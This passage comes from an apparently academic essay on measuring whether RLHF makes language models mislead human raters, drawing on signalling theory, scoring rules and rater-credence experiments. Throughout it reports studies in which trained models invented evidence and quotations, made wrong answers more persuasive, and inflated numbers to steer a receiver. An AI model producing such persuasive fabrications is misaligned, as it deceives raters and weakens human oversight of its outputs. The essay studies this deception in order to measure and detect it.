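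The researchers' main decoder read the first number in each message, but it failed when the format varied. In one condition, GPT-5.5 sent some messages like "Interval 7" and others like "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. It found 17% of the maximum possible information, while a corrected decoder found 54%. The researchers caught the mistake by checking the messages directly and recommend always including a measurement that does not depend on a fitted decoder.

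A decoder can also be too sensitive. If it detects patterns in word choice that no rater notices, its probabilities describe what an ideal reader could learn, and real raters may still be misled.

Another option is to train a classifier to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) agreed with human judgments for 78% of pairs. Pairwise judgments may also fail to produce clear groups, because a classifier can match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups answers by meaning, acknowledges this problem but finds that it rarely matters in practice.

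For code, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups programs that give the same outputs on a set of generated tests. This grouping helps find correct programs but is unsuitable for studying deception, because a program's behaviour is the state the rater is trying to judge. Two programs that behave identically can also differ greatly in how easy they are to read.

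### Grouping by the receiver's response

Hasani Balyani and colleagues count two phrases as the same message if they lead the receiver to the same action over the same range of states. The simplest version for raters has two signals, "approved" and "not approved". The experimenter estimates the probability that an approved answer is right by checking approved answers against the gold label.

This grouping is easy to use but discards a lot of information. In the earlier example with convincing and unconvincing answers, an approved answer was equally likely to be right before and after training, so this estimate would miss the rise in persuasive errors. The grouping also treats a rater who is 75% confident the same as one who is certain. Its groups depend on the rater too, since a lenient one will approve more wrong answers even if the text is the same.

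Grouping answers by how raters respond defines the signal by its effect. This makes it circular to claim that the signal persuades people, since every approved answer was approved by definition. Claims about accuracy are not circular, because the gold label does not depend on the raters, and approved answers could be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

The experimenter can avoid the circularity by using separate raters. One group's verdicts determine which answers count as persuasive, and a second group then judges the same answers. If the second group also accepts them, that is a finding, because the definition did not guarantee it. The experimenter can also use the first group's verdicts to learn which visible features predict approval, then predict approval of new answers before anyone judges them. Even then, the features may only accompany whatever persuades people. To find the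 cause, an experimenter would have to change one feature, such as an invented statistic, and keep the rest of the answer the same.

### Sender and receiver as one channel

Martínez argues that philosophers pay too much attention to individual signals. The sender turns states into signals, like an encoder, and the receiver turns signals into acts, like a decoder. Together they form a channel from states to acts, described by P(act given state). The channel's rate is I(S; A), the mutual information between states and acts.

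Martínez uses this view to question whether signals that meet Skyrms's definition are always manipulative. In two of the three states of the main game Skyrms uses to illustrate deception, a compromise act gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8, while the act that best fits the state gives the sender 2 and the receiver 10. Martínez constructs a channel halfway between the best achievable outcomes for the two players. In one version of this channel, one signal leads to the compromise act, and the sender sends that signal 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2.

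When the sender uses this signal in state 2, the receiver's credence in the true state falls from 1/3 to 0.3. The signal is misleading by both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's, and the sender gains from it. Martínez thinks calling this manipulation is awkward when the arrangement as a whole is fair. But an arrangement that is fair overall can still mislead someone in a particular state, so the example does not refute the definition.

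Davis, in the forum post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, accepts the channel analysis but would still call a single signal deceptive. Davis imagines a health agency that advises the public against masks so that doctors can have them. If the message is only a tool for producing useful actions, there is nothing to object to, but Davis distinguishes shared maps designed to reflect the world from maps designed to control other people's decisions. A reward for approval pushes a model towards the second kind of map whenever the approved answer differs from the correct one.

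A reply to Davis's post adds that deception stands out against mostly honest use, such as the genuine quotations readers are used to. This complicates all three groupings, because the frequencies in a model's own answers show what a well-informed reader would believe, but actual readers may rely on their experience of other writers.

For free text, the main attraction of the channel view is that it makes grouping unnecessary. There may be countless answers, but there are only a few states and acts, so an experimenter can count how often each act follows each state. Wen and colleagues' reading task provides an example. Let the state be the right option and the act be the option the rater endorses, counting "unsure" as a rejection of the model's choice. If the options are equally likely to be right and mistakes are equally common in both directions, the rate is

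1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

where e is the evaluation error rate.

| Training reward | Evaluation error rate | Approximate rate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 0.025 → 0.001 |
| Task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 0.015 → 0.021 |

With the general reward model, the raters' verdicts became almost unrelated to the truth. By the data-processing inequality, each rate is a lower bound on how much the raters could have learned from everything they saw, including the passage. The fall in the rate might mean that the answers became less informative, that the raters used the information less well, or both.

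With the task-specific reward model, the rate went up even though the raters did worse than chance. Mutual information doesn't depend on direction, and verdicts that are usually wrong are informative to anyone who knows to reverse them. The messages from Hasani Balyani and colleagues' models show the same thing. Without a hint about the theory, the models typically reported the true number plus the amount by which they wanted the receiver to overshoot. A receiver who knew this could subtract the excess and recover the exact number, but one who believed the message would be misled every time.

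## How to find out what raters believe

To tell whether an answer misled someone, an experimenter needs to know that person's credence in the true state before and after they see the answer. Under the log score, a rater whose credence in the true state falls from 50% to 25% has lost one bit of accuracy.

RLHF data usually contain neither number. Most records are choices between two answers, like those used to train the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Others are verdicts on single answers, like those used to train their task-specific reward model. Neither kind includes what the rater thought beforehand.

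### What approvals and preferences leave open

An approval shows that a rater's credence ended up above some threshold, say 50%, but not how far above or where the credence started. Suppose four raters judge the same wrong answer to a two-option question.

| Credence in the option the answer defends | Verdict | Change in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 60% | Approves | +2.00 |
| 50% → 55% | Approves | −0.15 |
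| 50% → 99% | Approves | −5.64 |
| 20% → 45% | Rejects | −0.54 |

The rater who started at 90% approves the answer even though its weak argument moved them closer to the truth, and the rater who started at 20% rejects it even though it misled them. The two who started at 50% give the same verdict, but one of them lost almost forty times as much accuracy as the other.

Approvals are still useful for comparing two models. Wen and colleagues assigned questions to raters at random, so raters' starting credences should have been similar for both models. The rise in false acceptances is therefore good evidence that the trained model's wrong answers left more raters over 50% confident that those answers were correct. It doesn't show whether either model's answers made raters less accurate than they were at the start.

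A preference between two answers reveals even less. If one answer defends option A, the other defends option B, and the rater cares only about correctness, then choosing the answer for A implies that the rater thinks A is more than 50% likely to be correct. But if both answers defend A, the choice doesn't show how likely the rater thinks A is. Similarly, a rater who prefers one program to another might give them a 90% and an 80% chance of working, or 10% and 5%.

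Pooling many choices does not solve this. If every answer to a question became more convincing by the same amount, the Bradley–Terry model's predictions would stay the same. If 73% of raters choose an answer, all the raters may lean slightly towards it, or 73% may be sure it is better while 27% are sure it is worse.

### Wen and colleagues' confidence scale

Wen and colleagues' five-point scale is closer to a measure of credence than a yes or no would be. On the reading task, it ran from "The answer is A (100% confidence)" through "I'm not sure (50% confidence)" to 100% confidence in B. But the raters reported their confidence only once, with the question, the story and the model's argument all on the same screen.

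The payments on the programming task also gave raters a reason to exaggerate. A verdict with 100% confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. If p is the rater's credence that the verdict is right, the expected payments are:

- **100% confidence:** 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- **75% confidence:** 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
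- **Unsure:** 2

Claiming full confidence earns more on average than claiming 75% when 1 + 8p is greater than 2 + 2p, or when p is above 1/6. It earns more than "unsure" when p is above 1/8. Since raters can always pick the verdict they think is more likely, p is never below 1/2. A rater who wanted to earn as much as possible on average would therefore claim certainty every time, even when guessing.

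Wen and colleagues knew this was not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage raters from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities.

The raters did not simply choose the confidence level that paid most, however. The extra wrong programs they accepted after RLHF were mainly ones they marked as correct with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Moderate caution about money would not explain the choice, because even someone who valued each doubling of the payment equally would choose full confidence at even odds. Many raters may have reported their confidence sincerely despite the payments, but nobody can tell which ones did.

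On the reading task, raters earned the same for a verdict whether they chose 75% or 100% confidence, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully. After the model was trained with RLHF, raters accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence. This suggests that they really had become more confident, but it doesn't show by how much.

The scale is also too coarse for the log score. One rater who is 100% confident in a wrong answer would score minus infinity, which would make the average for the whole study minus infinity too. If the rater chose "100%" because it was the nearest of the five levels, their credence in the truth could be anything from 0 to 12.5%, and their log score anything from minus infinity to −3.

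### A payment that rewards honesty

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines a scoring rule as proper if people maximise their expected payoff by reporting their actual beliefs. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) used a quadratic rule, which is proper. People who reported a probability r that a message was true earned 100(1 − (1 − r)²) points if it was true and 100(1 − r²) points if it was false.

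The proof that this rule is proper is short. Suppose someone's real credence is p. Their expected number of points is

100 × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²].

Multiplying out the squares gives p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The expected number of points is therefore

100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and reduces the payment otherwise, so honest reporting is the unique best choice.

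The next table compares the programming payments with a quadratic rule that also pays at most $9. Each cell gives the expected payment for a rater who leans towards calling the program correct.

| Credence that the program is correct | Payment rule | Report 100% | Report 75% | Report 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wen and colleagues | **$5.00** | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 50% | Quadratic | $4.50 | $6.19 | **$6.75** |
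| 75% | Wen and colleagues | **$7.00** | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 75% | Quadratic | $6.75 | **$7.31** | $6.75 |
| 95% | Wen and colleagues | **$8.60** | $3.90 | $2.00 |
| 95% | Quadratic | **$8.55** | $8.21 | $6.75 |

Because the loss depends only on the distance between r and p, the best report on a five-point scale is the level nearest to the rater's credence. Wen and colleagues could have kept their scale and changed only the payments. The drawback is that small exaggerations cost little. A rater with a credence of 75% who claims certainty loses only 56 cents on average.

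This proof assumes that people care only about their average earnings. Cautious people might move their reports towards 50% to reduce the risk of a low payment. To avoid this, economists often use a binarized scoring rule, in which the report determines the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of a payment. People who want the prize should then maximise their chance of winning it, however they feel about risk. The prize must still be worth the same to them in every state, which seems reasonable for a rater with no stake in whether a stranger's program works.

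In practice, people do not always tell the truth under a proper rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that people misreported more when told about the binarized rule's incentives, and that their reports moved towards the middle of the scale. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. The economists' later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), reaches the same conclusion about the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs.

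This bias could hide a good deal of deception. Suppose an argument lowers a rater's credence in the truth from 50% to 10%, but the rater reports 25%. The measured loss is 1 bit, while the real loss is 2.3 bits. The best available practice is to use a proper scoring rule, tell raters truthfully that honest reports give them the best chance of winning the prize, and offer the formula afterwards to anyone who wants it.

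### How AI answers change people's credences

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers, with explanations, to either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

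People could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. Participants used to easier questions might have expected better performance even without reading a persuasive explanation.

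The experiment on length avoids this problem because the researchers themselves varied the explanations. Some answers to the exam questions came with about 115 words of explanation from GPT-3.5, while others had only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Extra length therefore tends to make people's credences more accurate when the answer is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues paid people a flat fee. They asked for credences only after people had seen the answer, so their results compare one explanation with another, not an explanation with none.

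#### Before and after an argument

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did ask people beforehand. Their 68 judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did so again after a conversation with GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model debated each other. In others, a single adviser argued for a position that the researchers had assigned at random. Combining the published subgroups for the single adviser gives these results:

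| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Either | 448 | 61% | 60% |

The adviser helped people a great deal when it argued for the right answer and misled them badly when it argued for a wrong one, so on average it seems to have had almost no effect. Publishing only the bottom row would hide this, so experimenters should report changes in credence separately for right and wrong answers.

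The confidence ratings are harder to use. Rahman and colleagues class initial confidence of 0 to 40% as low. But a judge who thinks a true-or-false verdict has only a 30% chance of being right should give the opposite verdict, so at least some judges probably used the scale to report how strongly they felt, not a probability. Asking "What is the probability that this claim is true?" would avoid the ambiguity.

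*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the measure needed here. It used questions from QuALITY, as did Wen and colleagues, whose reading model learned to argue by imitating arguments from this study. Judges, who could not read the story, reported a probability for each of the two options at the start and after every round of argument. They received a log score with a small penalty for each extra round. The initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, as one would expect for questions about unfamiliar fiction.

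Michael and colleagues then calculated the average change in judges' log score per round. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round when two people debated. They gained only 0.01 bits when one person argued for a randomly assigned option, although they ended up favouring the right option 74% of the time.

Overconfidence can produce such a small gain despite fairly good verdicts. Imagine a judge who always starts at 50%, ends up 90% sure, and is right 74% of the time. The average gain is

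0.74 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.26 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.02 bits.

If the same judge had ended up 74% sure each time, the gain would have been 0.17 bits. In every version of the experiment, judges in the study were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, which their verdicts alone would not have shown.

The incentives were weaker than the log score suggests because Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and used the scores only for a leaderboard. A log score is proper for someone who wants a high average score, but people competing for first place may gain by taking risks.

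#### How far people move

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides strong evidence against calculating one of the two reports with Bayes' rule instead of collecting it. In the experiment, 377 people saw photographs of faces and reported the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI system then gave its opinion, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their reports. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of credences, and participants were paid by a binarized quadratic rule.

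The system labelled 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of the others as "over 21". If its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that a person with this label was over 21 by 83/30, or about 2.8. The table compares that benchmark with the actual averages when the label was "over 21".

| Credence before | Bayesian benchmark | Average credence after |
|---|---|---|
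| About 2.5% | About 7% | About 32% |
| About 45% | About 69% | About 53% |

People who were nearly certain changed their beliefs much more than the Bayesian benchmark implied they should, and people who were unsure changed theirs too little. The benchmark is rough, because the system and the participant judged the same photograph and probably found the same faces difficult. But allowing for shared mistakes would make the Bayesian changes smaller, so it could not explain why the nearly certain people changed their beliefs so much. When the system confirmed what people already strongly believed, their beliefs hardly changed.

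Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI system was, but this made little difference to how those participants revised their beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also suggests that people are slow to learn how far to trust an AI system. After seeing the system succeed or fail, people changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Raters may therefore keep trusting fluent wrong answers for some time after they begin to discover the mistakes.

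### Unstable judgments

Measuring a change in credence assumes that the rater has a reasonably stable credence to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses used in RLHF do not reflect stable preferences. One annotator in their data gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which the model answered "Hello" with a greeting.

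Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The remaining annotators also gave higher harm ratings, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency.

There are other possible explanations. A narrow majority in a small group can change when one person leaves, and people who rate almost everything as extremely harmful will look consistent because they have little room to contradict themselves. Harmfulness is also a matter of values, whereas a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments about clear differences in quality are probably more stable. The 18.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often raters would change their verdicts on correctness.

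Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their preferences. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One person had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

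This suggests that experimenters should record the initial credence at the time rather than ask raters to recall it later. It does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since the page showed only one response and people may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. The finding also weakens the evidence from raters' explanations in Wen and colleagues' study. The rater who cited invented statistics may have been right about what was persuasive, or may have looked for a reason after deciding.

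Random inconsistency in raters' reports can look like deception. Suppose a rater has a credence of 50% but reports 30% or 70% at random. The mean log score is then −1.13 bits instead of −1. If raters report exactly 50% at the start and give noisier numbers later, their accuracy will appear to fall by 0.13 bits even if the answer did not change their beliefs.

### A before-and-after experiment

An experiment on the reading task could avoid most of these problems with four steps:

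1. The rater sees the question and its two options, and reports the probability that option A is right.
2. The rater gets three minutes with the story. At random, the screen also shows an argument from the reference policy, an argument from the trained model, or no argument.
3. The rater reports the probability again.
4. At the end of the session, the software picks one report at random, and a binarized quadratic rule uses it to set the chance of winning a prize.

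Paying raters for one report chosen at random, as Kovach and colleagues did, prevents them from using one report to insure against a mistake in the other. The experimenter can count a final probability above 50% as approval, which allows comparison with the earlier results. Asking for a separately paid verdict would be riskier, because paying people for a belief can change how they make the related decision. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) analyses which questions can be paid for without changing that decision.

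The group that gets no argument is necessary because the story also changes what raters believe. Suppose typical raters responded as follows when the model's argument defended the wrong option.

| What the rater sees | Credence in the right option | Change in log score | Difference from story alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 50% → 64% | +0.36 | – |
| Story and reference policy's argument | 50% → 56% | +0.16 | −0.19 |
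| Story and trained model's argument | 50% → 45% | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The story made raters more accurate, and the reference policy's argument reduced that gain. Without the control group, the argument would appear to have improved their accuracy. Comparing against the control group also accounts for noisy reports and the effect of thinking about a question twice, provided these are similar in all three groups.

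Asking for an initial credence might affect the result, since people may be reluctant to abandon a number they have just given. Some raters in each group should therefore skip the first report. Random assignment makes starting credences equal on average, so the experimenter can still compare these raters' final scores across the three groups. The experimenter still needs the first report to identify which individual raters an argument misled.

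The slider should run from 1% to 99% to keep the log score finite. Raters should also judge a few questions again in a later session, so the experimenter can estimate how much their reports vary by chance.

The study need not be very large. If the changes in log score have a standard deviation of about one bit, roughly 400 judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 bits. At three minutes per judgment, three groups would take 60 hours, compared with the 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen and colleagues' study. The study would actually need somewhat more judgments, because those by the same rater or about the same question are not independent.

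Programs need a different control group because the program is both the signal and what the rater is judging. Raters would first report the probability that a program they have not yet seen will pass all its tests. Control raters could then run the program on their own inputs without seeing its code. Comparing them with raters who also see the code would show whether reading it helps people find mistakes or makes them trust a faulty program more.

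## Whether the model before RLHF is an honest baseline

In the made-up figures for the before-and-after experiment, raters who saw the reference policy's argument ended up better informed than they began, but worse informed than raters who saw only the story. Whether a signal misled someone and whether the sender benefited from it both depend on the baseline.

The baseline for misleading is a set of beliefs, while the baseline for benefit is a payoff. Comparing a model before and after RLHF seems to supply both at once, but only if the earlier model is a suitable standard for each. These are the main candidates:

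| Baseline | What it helps to judge | In the reading experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's prior | Whether the signal misled | The rater's credence before seeing the story or the argument |
| Another available message | Whether the signal misled | The rater's credence after a different argument |
| The average sender | Whether the signal misled | How often similar answers from other writers are right |
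| Full knowledge of the truth | Whether the sender benefited | The model's reward from a judge who knows the right option |
| The sender's earlier strategy | Whether the sender benefited | The average reward of the model before RLHF |

### Misled compared with what

Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test uses the receiver's prior. Sobel gives the prior no special status and compares a message with the others that the sender could have sent. Write μ(m) for the receiver's credences after message m. The message is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message n, one that leaves the true state with at least some credence, such that

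μ(m) = p × μ(n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of credences that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, m produces the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with falsehood.

In the two-state mating game, if the amphibious female sends signal 3, the male's credences stay at (1/2, 1/2), so she has not misled him relative to his prior. But signal 2 would have made him certain of her type, with credences (0, 1). Signal 3 is deceptive on Sobel's definition because (1/2, 1/2) is an equal mixture of (0, 1) and the completely false (1, 0). It also earns her a payoff of 12, the most she can get, so it is what Sobel calls a bluff, a message that deceives for the sender's benefit.

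Under this definition, senders are responsible only for what they could have changed. If the receiver ignores every message, nobody deceives him, however wrong he is. A sender with a finite set of messages always has at least one that is not deceptive. Silence is also deceptive if the sender could have said something that brought the receiver closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis would describe many such cases as keeping someone in the dark, which they do not count as deception.

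Sobel's definition is hard to apply to a language model because the model can write almost anything. With two states, a message is deceptive whenever another available message would have given the receiver more credence in the truth. A correct answer that leaves a rater 80% confident in the truth would be deceptive if a slightly better argument would have made them 81% confident. An experimenter could limit the available messages, for example to 20 answers sampled from the reference policy, but whether an answer counted as deceptive would then depend on which answers were sampled.

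With three or more states, the definition can instead be too lenient. It counts a message as deceptive only if the true state's credence shrinks by at least as large a factor as the credence of every other state that n leaves possible. The earlier note claiming that a program handles unusual inputs moved a rater from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0) when the second state was true. Every standard measure of accuracy counts that as a step away from the truth. But Sobel's definition does not count the note as deceptive compared with a silence that leaves the rater's credences unchanged, because the note rules out the false state "broken".

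McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, brings in the wider population of senders. The receiver knows how senders use a signal on average but not how any particular sender uses it. Fallis and Lewis set out McWhirter's two conditions for a sender G to "misuse" signal M in state S:

- P(S given M from G) is greater than P(S given M from the population).
- For some false state S′, P(S′ given M from the population) is greater than P(S′ given M from G).

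A receiver who relies on the average will then give the true state too little credence and some false state too much. For example, suppose raters have learned from other writers that answers containing quotations are right 80% of the time, but one model's answers with quotations are right only 50% of the time. When that model gives a wrong answer with a quotation, it misuses the signal. With only two states, too little credence in the true one implies too much in the false one, and vice versa, so an experimenter only has to compare two accuracy figures.

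Fallis and Lewis argue that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It is not necessary because if every sender in a population uses the same misleading strategy, nobody departs from the average, so there is no misuse. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose a signal from the average sender moves the receiver's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and the first state is true. If one unusual sender always uses the signal in the first two states and never in the third, its true meaning from that sender is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both conditions hold, although the signal has made the receiver's beliefs more accurate.

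The first of these objections matters for RLHF. In the earlier example with convincing and unconvincing answers, training raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from 40% to 67%, but a convincing answer was right 60% of the time both before and after. If the reference policy represents the average sender, the trained model does not misuse convincingness. If the average sender is a careful human writer whose convincing answers are right 90% of the time, the models before and after training misuse it equally. The change that Wen and colleagues wanted to measure does not show up with either population.

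### Benefited compared with what

McWhirter adopts Skyrms's test of benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what she would have received if the receiver had been fully informed. Fallis and Lewis would also check whether her whole strategy has a higher payoff than the one it replaced, so the result depends on what the earlier strategy was.

If the females in the two-state mating game had previously revealed their types, they had good reason to switch to the misleading strategy, and the signal could be deception. If they had previously sent the same signal whatever their type, with a payoff of 12 every time, switching was a mistake that selection would eventually correct. The signal, the male's beliefs and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

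In Fallis and Lewis's third game, whether a signal benefits its sender depends on which baseline is used. The game has three equally likely types of female (terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic) but only two signals. At first, terrestrial females send signal 1 and the others send signal 2. Amphibious females then begin to send signal 1 two-sevenths of the time. A male who receives signal 1 moves from a credence of 1/3 in each type to 7/9 for terrestrial and 2/9 for amphibious, so he is misled whenever the female is amphibious.

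| Compared with | Sender's payoff | Does she benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| A male who knows her type | 5 instead of 10 | No |
| Her average over the signals she now sends | 5 instead of 2.9 | Yes |
| The females' earlier strategy | 7.6 instead of 7.3, averaged over all types | Yes |

By Skyrms's standard this is not deception, because the female would do better if the male knew the truth. But she has no signal that would tell him, and signal 1 benefits her more than signal 2, so selection makes the misleading signal more common. If the benefit test is meant to explain why a signal persists, Skyrms's baseline gives the wrong answer here.

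Using the reference policy as the earlier strategy makes the test too easy for a model trained with RLHF to pass. In the ideal RLHF solution, average reward rises with the pressure β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Successful training therefore always benefits the policy relative to its starting point, whether it makes the policy more misleading or more truthful.

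A more useful test is to measure how much of the gain in approval came from wrong answers. In the example with convincing answers, the approval rate rose by 25 percentage points, 15 from right answers and 10 from wrong ones. If the reward had favoured only correctness, the policy would still have benefited from training, but none of the gain would have come from wrong answers.

### What the reference policy had already learned

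There is a good case for using the reference policy to measure what RLHF changed. RLHF starts from that policy, its objective penalizes distance from it, and the ideal solution is a reweighted version of it. The two models also share their architecture and most of their training. If raters judge both without knowing which is which, differences between the two models' ratings are good evidence of what RLHF did.

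However, the size of the change does not measure how misleading either model is. Wen and colleagues' reading model was already inventing evidence before RLHF, and raters accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. Both comparisons used the same starting model, so the gap of nearly six points shows how much the rate can vary with the questions and raters.

These rates do not prove that the starting model misled people. A rater who tossed a coin would accept 50% of wrong answers. Raters who had three minutes with the story and no argument would probably accept fewer, but without such a control group nobody knows whether they would accept 45% or 25%. At 45%, the starting model's errors did little harm on average, while at 25% they were misleading before RLHF began.

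The starting model's training data are a stronger reason to doubt its honesty. Wen and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues. In each debate, one person argued for the right option and another for the wrong one. The study also had "consultancies" with a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong option half the time.

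The people assigned wrong options had good reason to argue well. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their option, and separate leaderboards ranked those defending right and wrong answers. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of judges' mistakes in the human consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

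Wen and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 531 of these examples and mention no step that removed arguments for wrong options. If those arguments were left in, about half of what the model imitated was probably skilled advocacy for a false answer. Even without them, it would have imitated people who were trying to win an argument. Michael and colleagues had designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with an adviser who deliberately misleads the judge half the time, so a model that imitates this material is an odd choice for an honest baseline.

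In the debates, the software also highlighted quotations that matched the story exactly, so judges could trust them. The reading experiment lacked this safeguard. A model that learned the style of these arguments could produce passages that looked like quotations without having the source. If the stories were also cut short during fine-tuning, as they were during RLHF, the model would have had to imitate quotations from pages it had never received. Some of the invented evidence might then come from imitation, with RLHF making it more persuasive.

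Before RLHF, the programming model was much closer to an honest baseline than the reading model, though it was not very competent. It was trained to imitate correct solutions to the problems, so its wrong programs were mostly failed attempts at right ones. Raters accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs.

A separate difficulty is that, before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Any training that made its arguments coherent would make both its right and wrong answers more persuasive, so a rise in false acceptances could partly reflect ordinary improvement in writing. This explanation fits poorly with the run that used the task-specific reward model, since raters there probably accepted fewer of the right answers, but it remains possible for the other runs.

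The choice of reference policy is also less obvious when developers train in several rounds. Suppose raters accept 40% of a model's wrong answers before any RLHF, 60% after the first round and 55% after the second. The second round made the model's wrong answers less persuasive, but they are still more persuasive than they were before RLHF. An experimenter who reports only one of these comparisons can make the same model look better or worse.

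### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration is another reason to think of the model before RLHF as honest. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why models tend to be calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. When s is 1, nothing has changed yet, and increasing it slightly changes the cross-entropy at the rate

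q(A) − p(A),

where p(A) is how often texts in A really occur. If the model gives A too much probability, it can improve by lowering s, and if it gives A too little, by raising s. A model that can no longer improve in this way must have q(A) = p(A). This is weaker than full calibration because it concerns a single threshold, but training pushes the model towards it. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, so the same push no longer applies.

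*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. The paper describes a wider pattern in which base models are often calibrated and models with further training may not be. There is little newer evidence comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and Cohan, for example, measured how the released versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro express confidence, but did not compare them with earlier versions.

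A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned. They prove that, under certain conditions, a calibrated pretrained model must generate false ones at a rate at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, at least roughly 20% of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

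Calibration is also a property of the model's probabilities, which readers usually don't see. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% probability to one date for a person's birthday and 40% to another. If the software samples answers from these probabilities, it will state the first date 60% of the time and the second 40%, possibly in equally confident words. The probabilities are honest in a sense, but someone who reads a single answer can't see them.

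Losing calibration does not make a model more misleading. Suppose a model answers many questions with two options each. On every question it gives one option a probability of 70%, and that option is right 70% of the time. RLHF then gives the favoured option one extra point of reward, with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1.

| | Probability of the favoured option | How often that option is right | Accuracy of sampled answers |
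|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| After RLHF | 86% | 70% | 65% |

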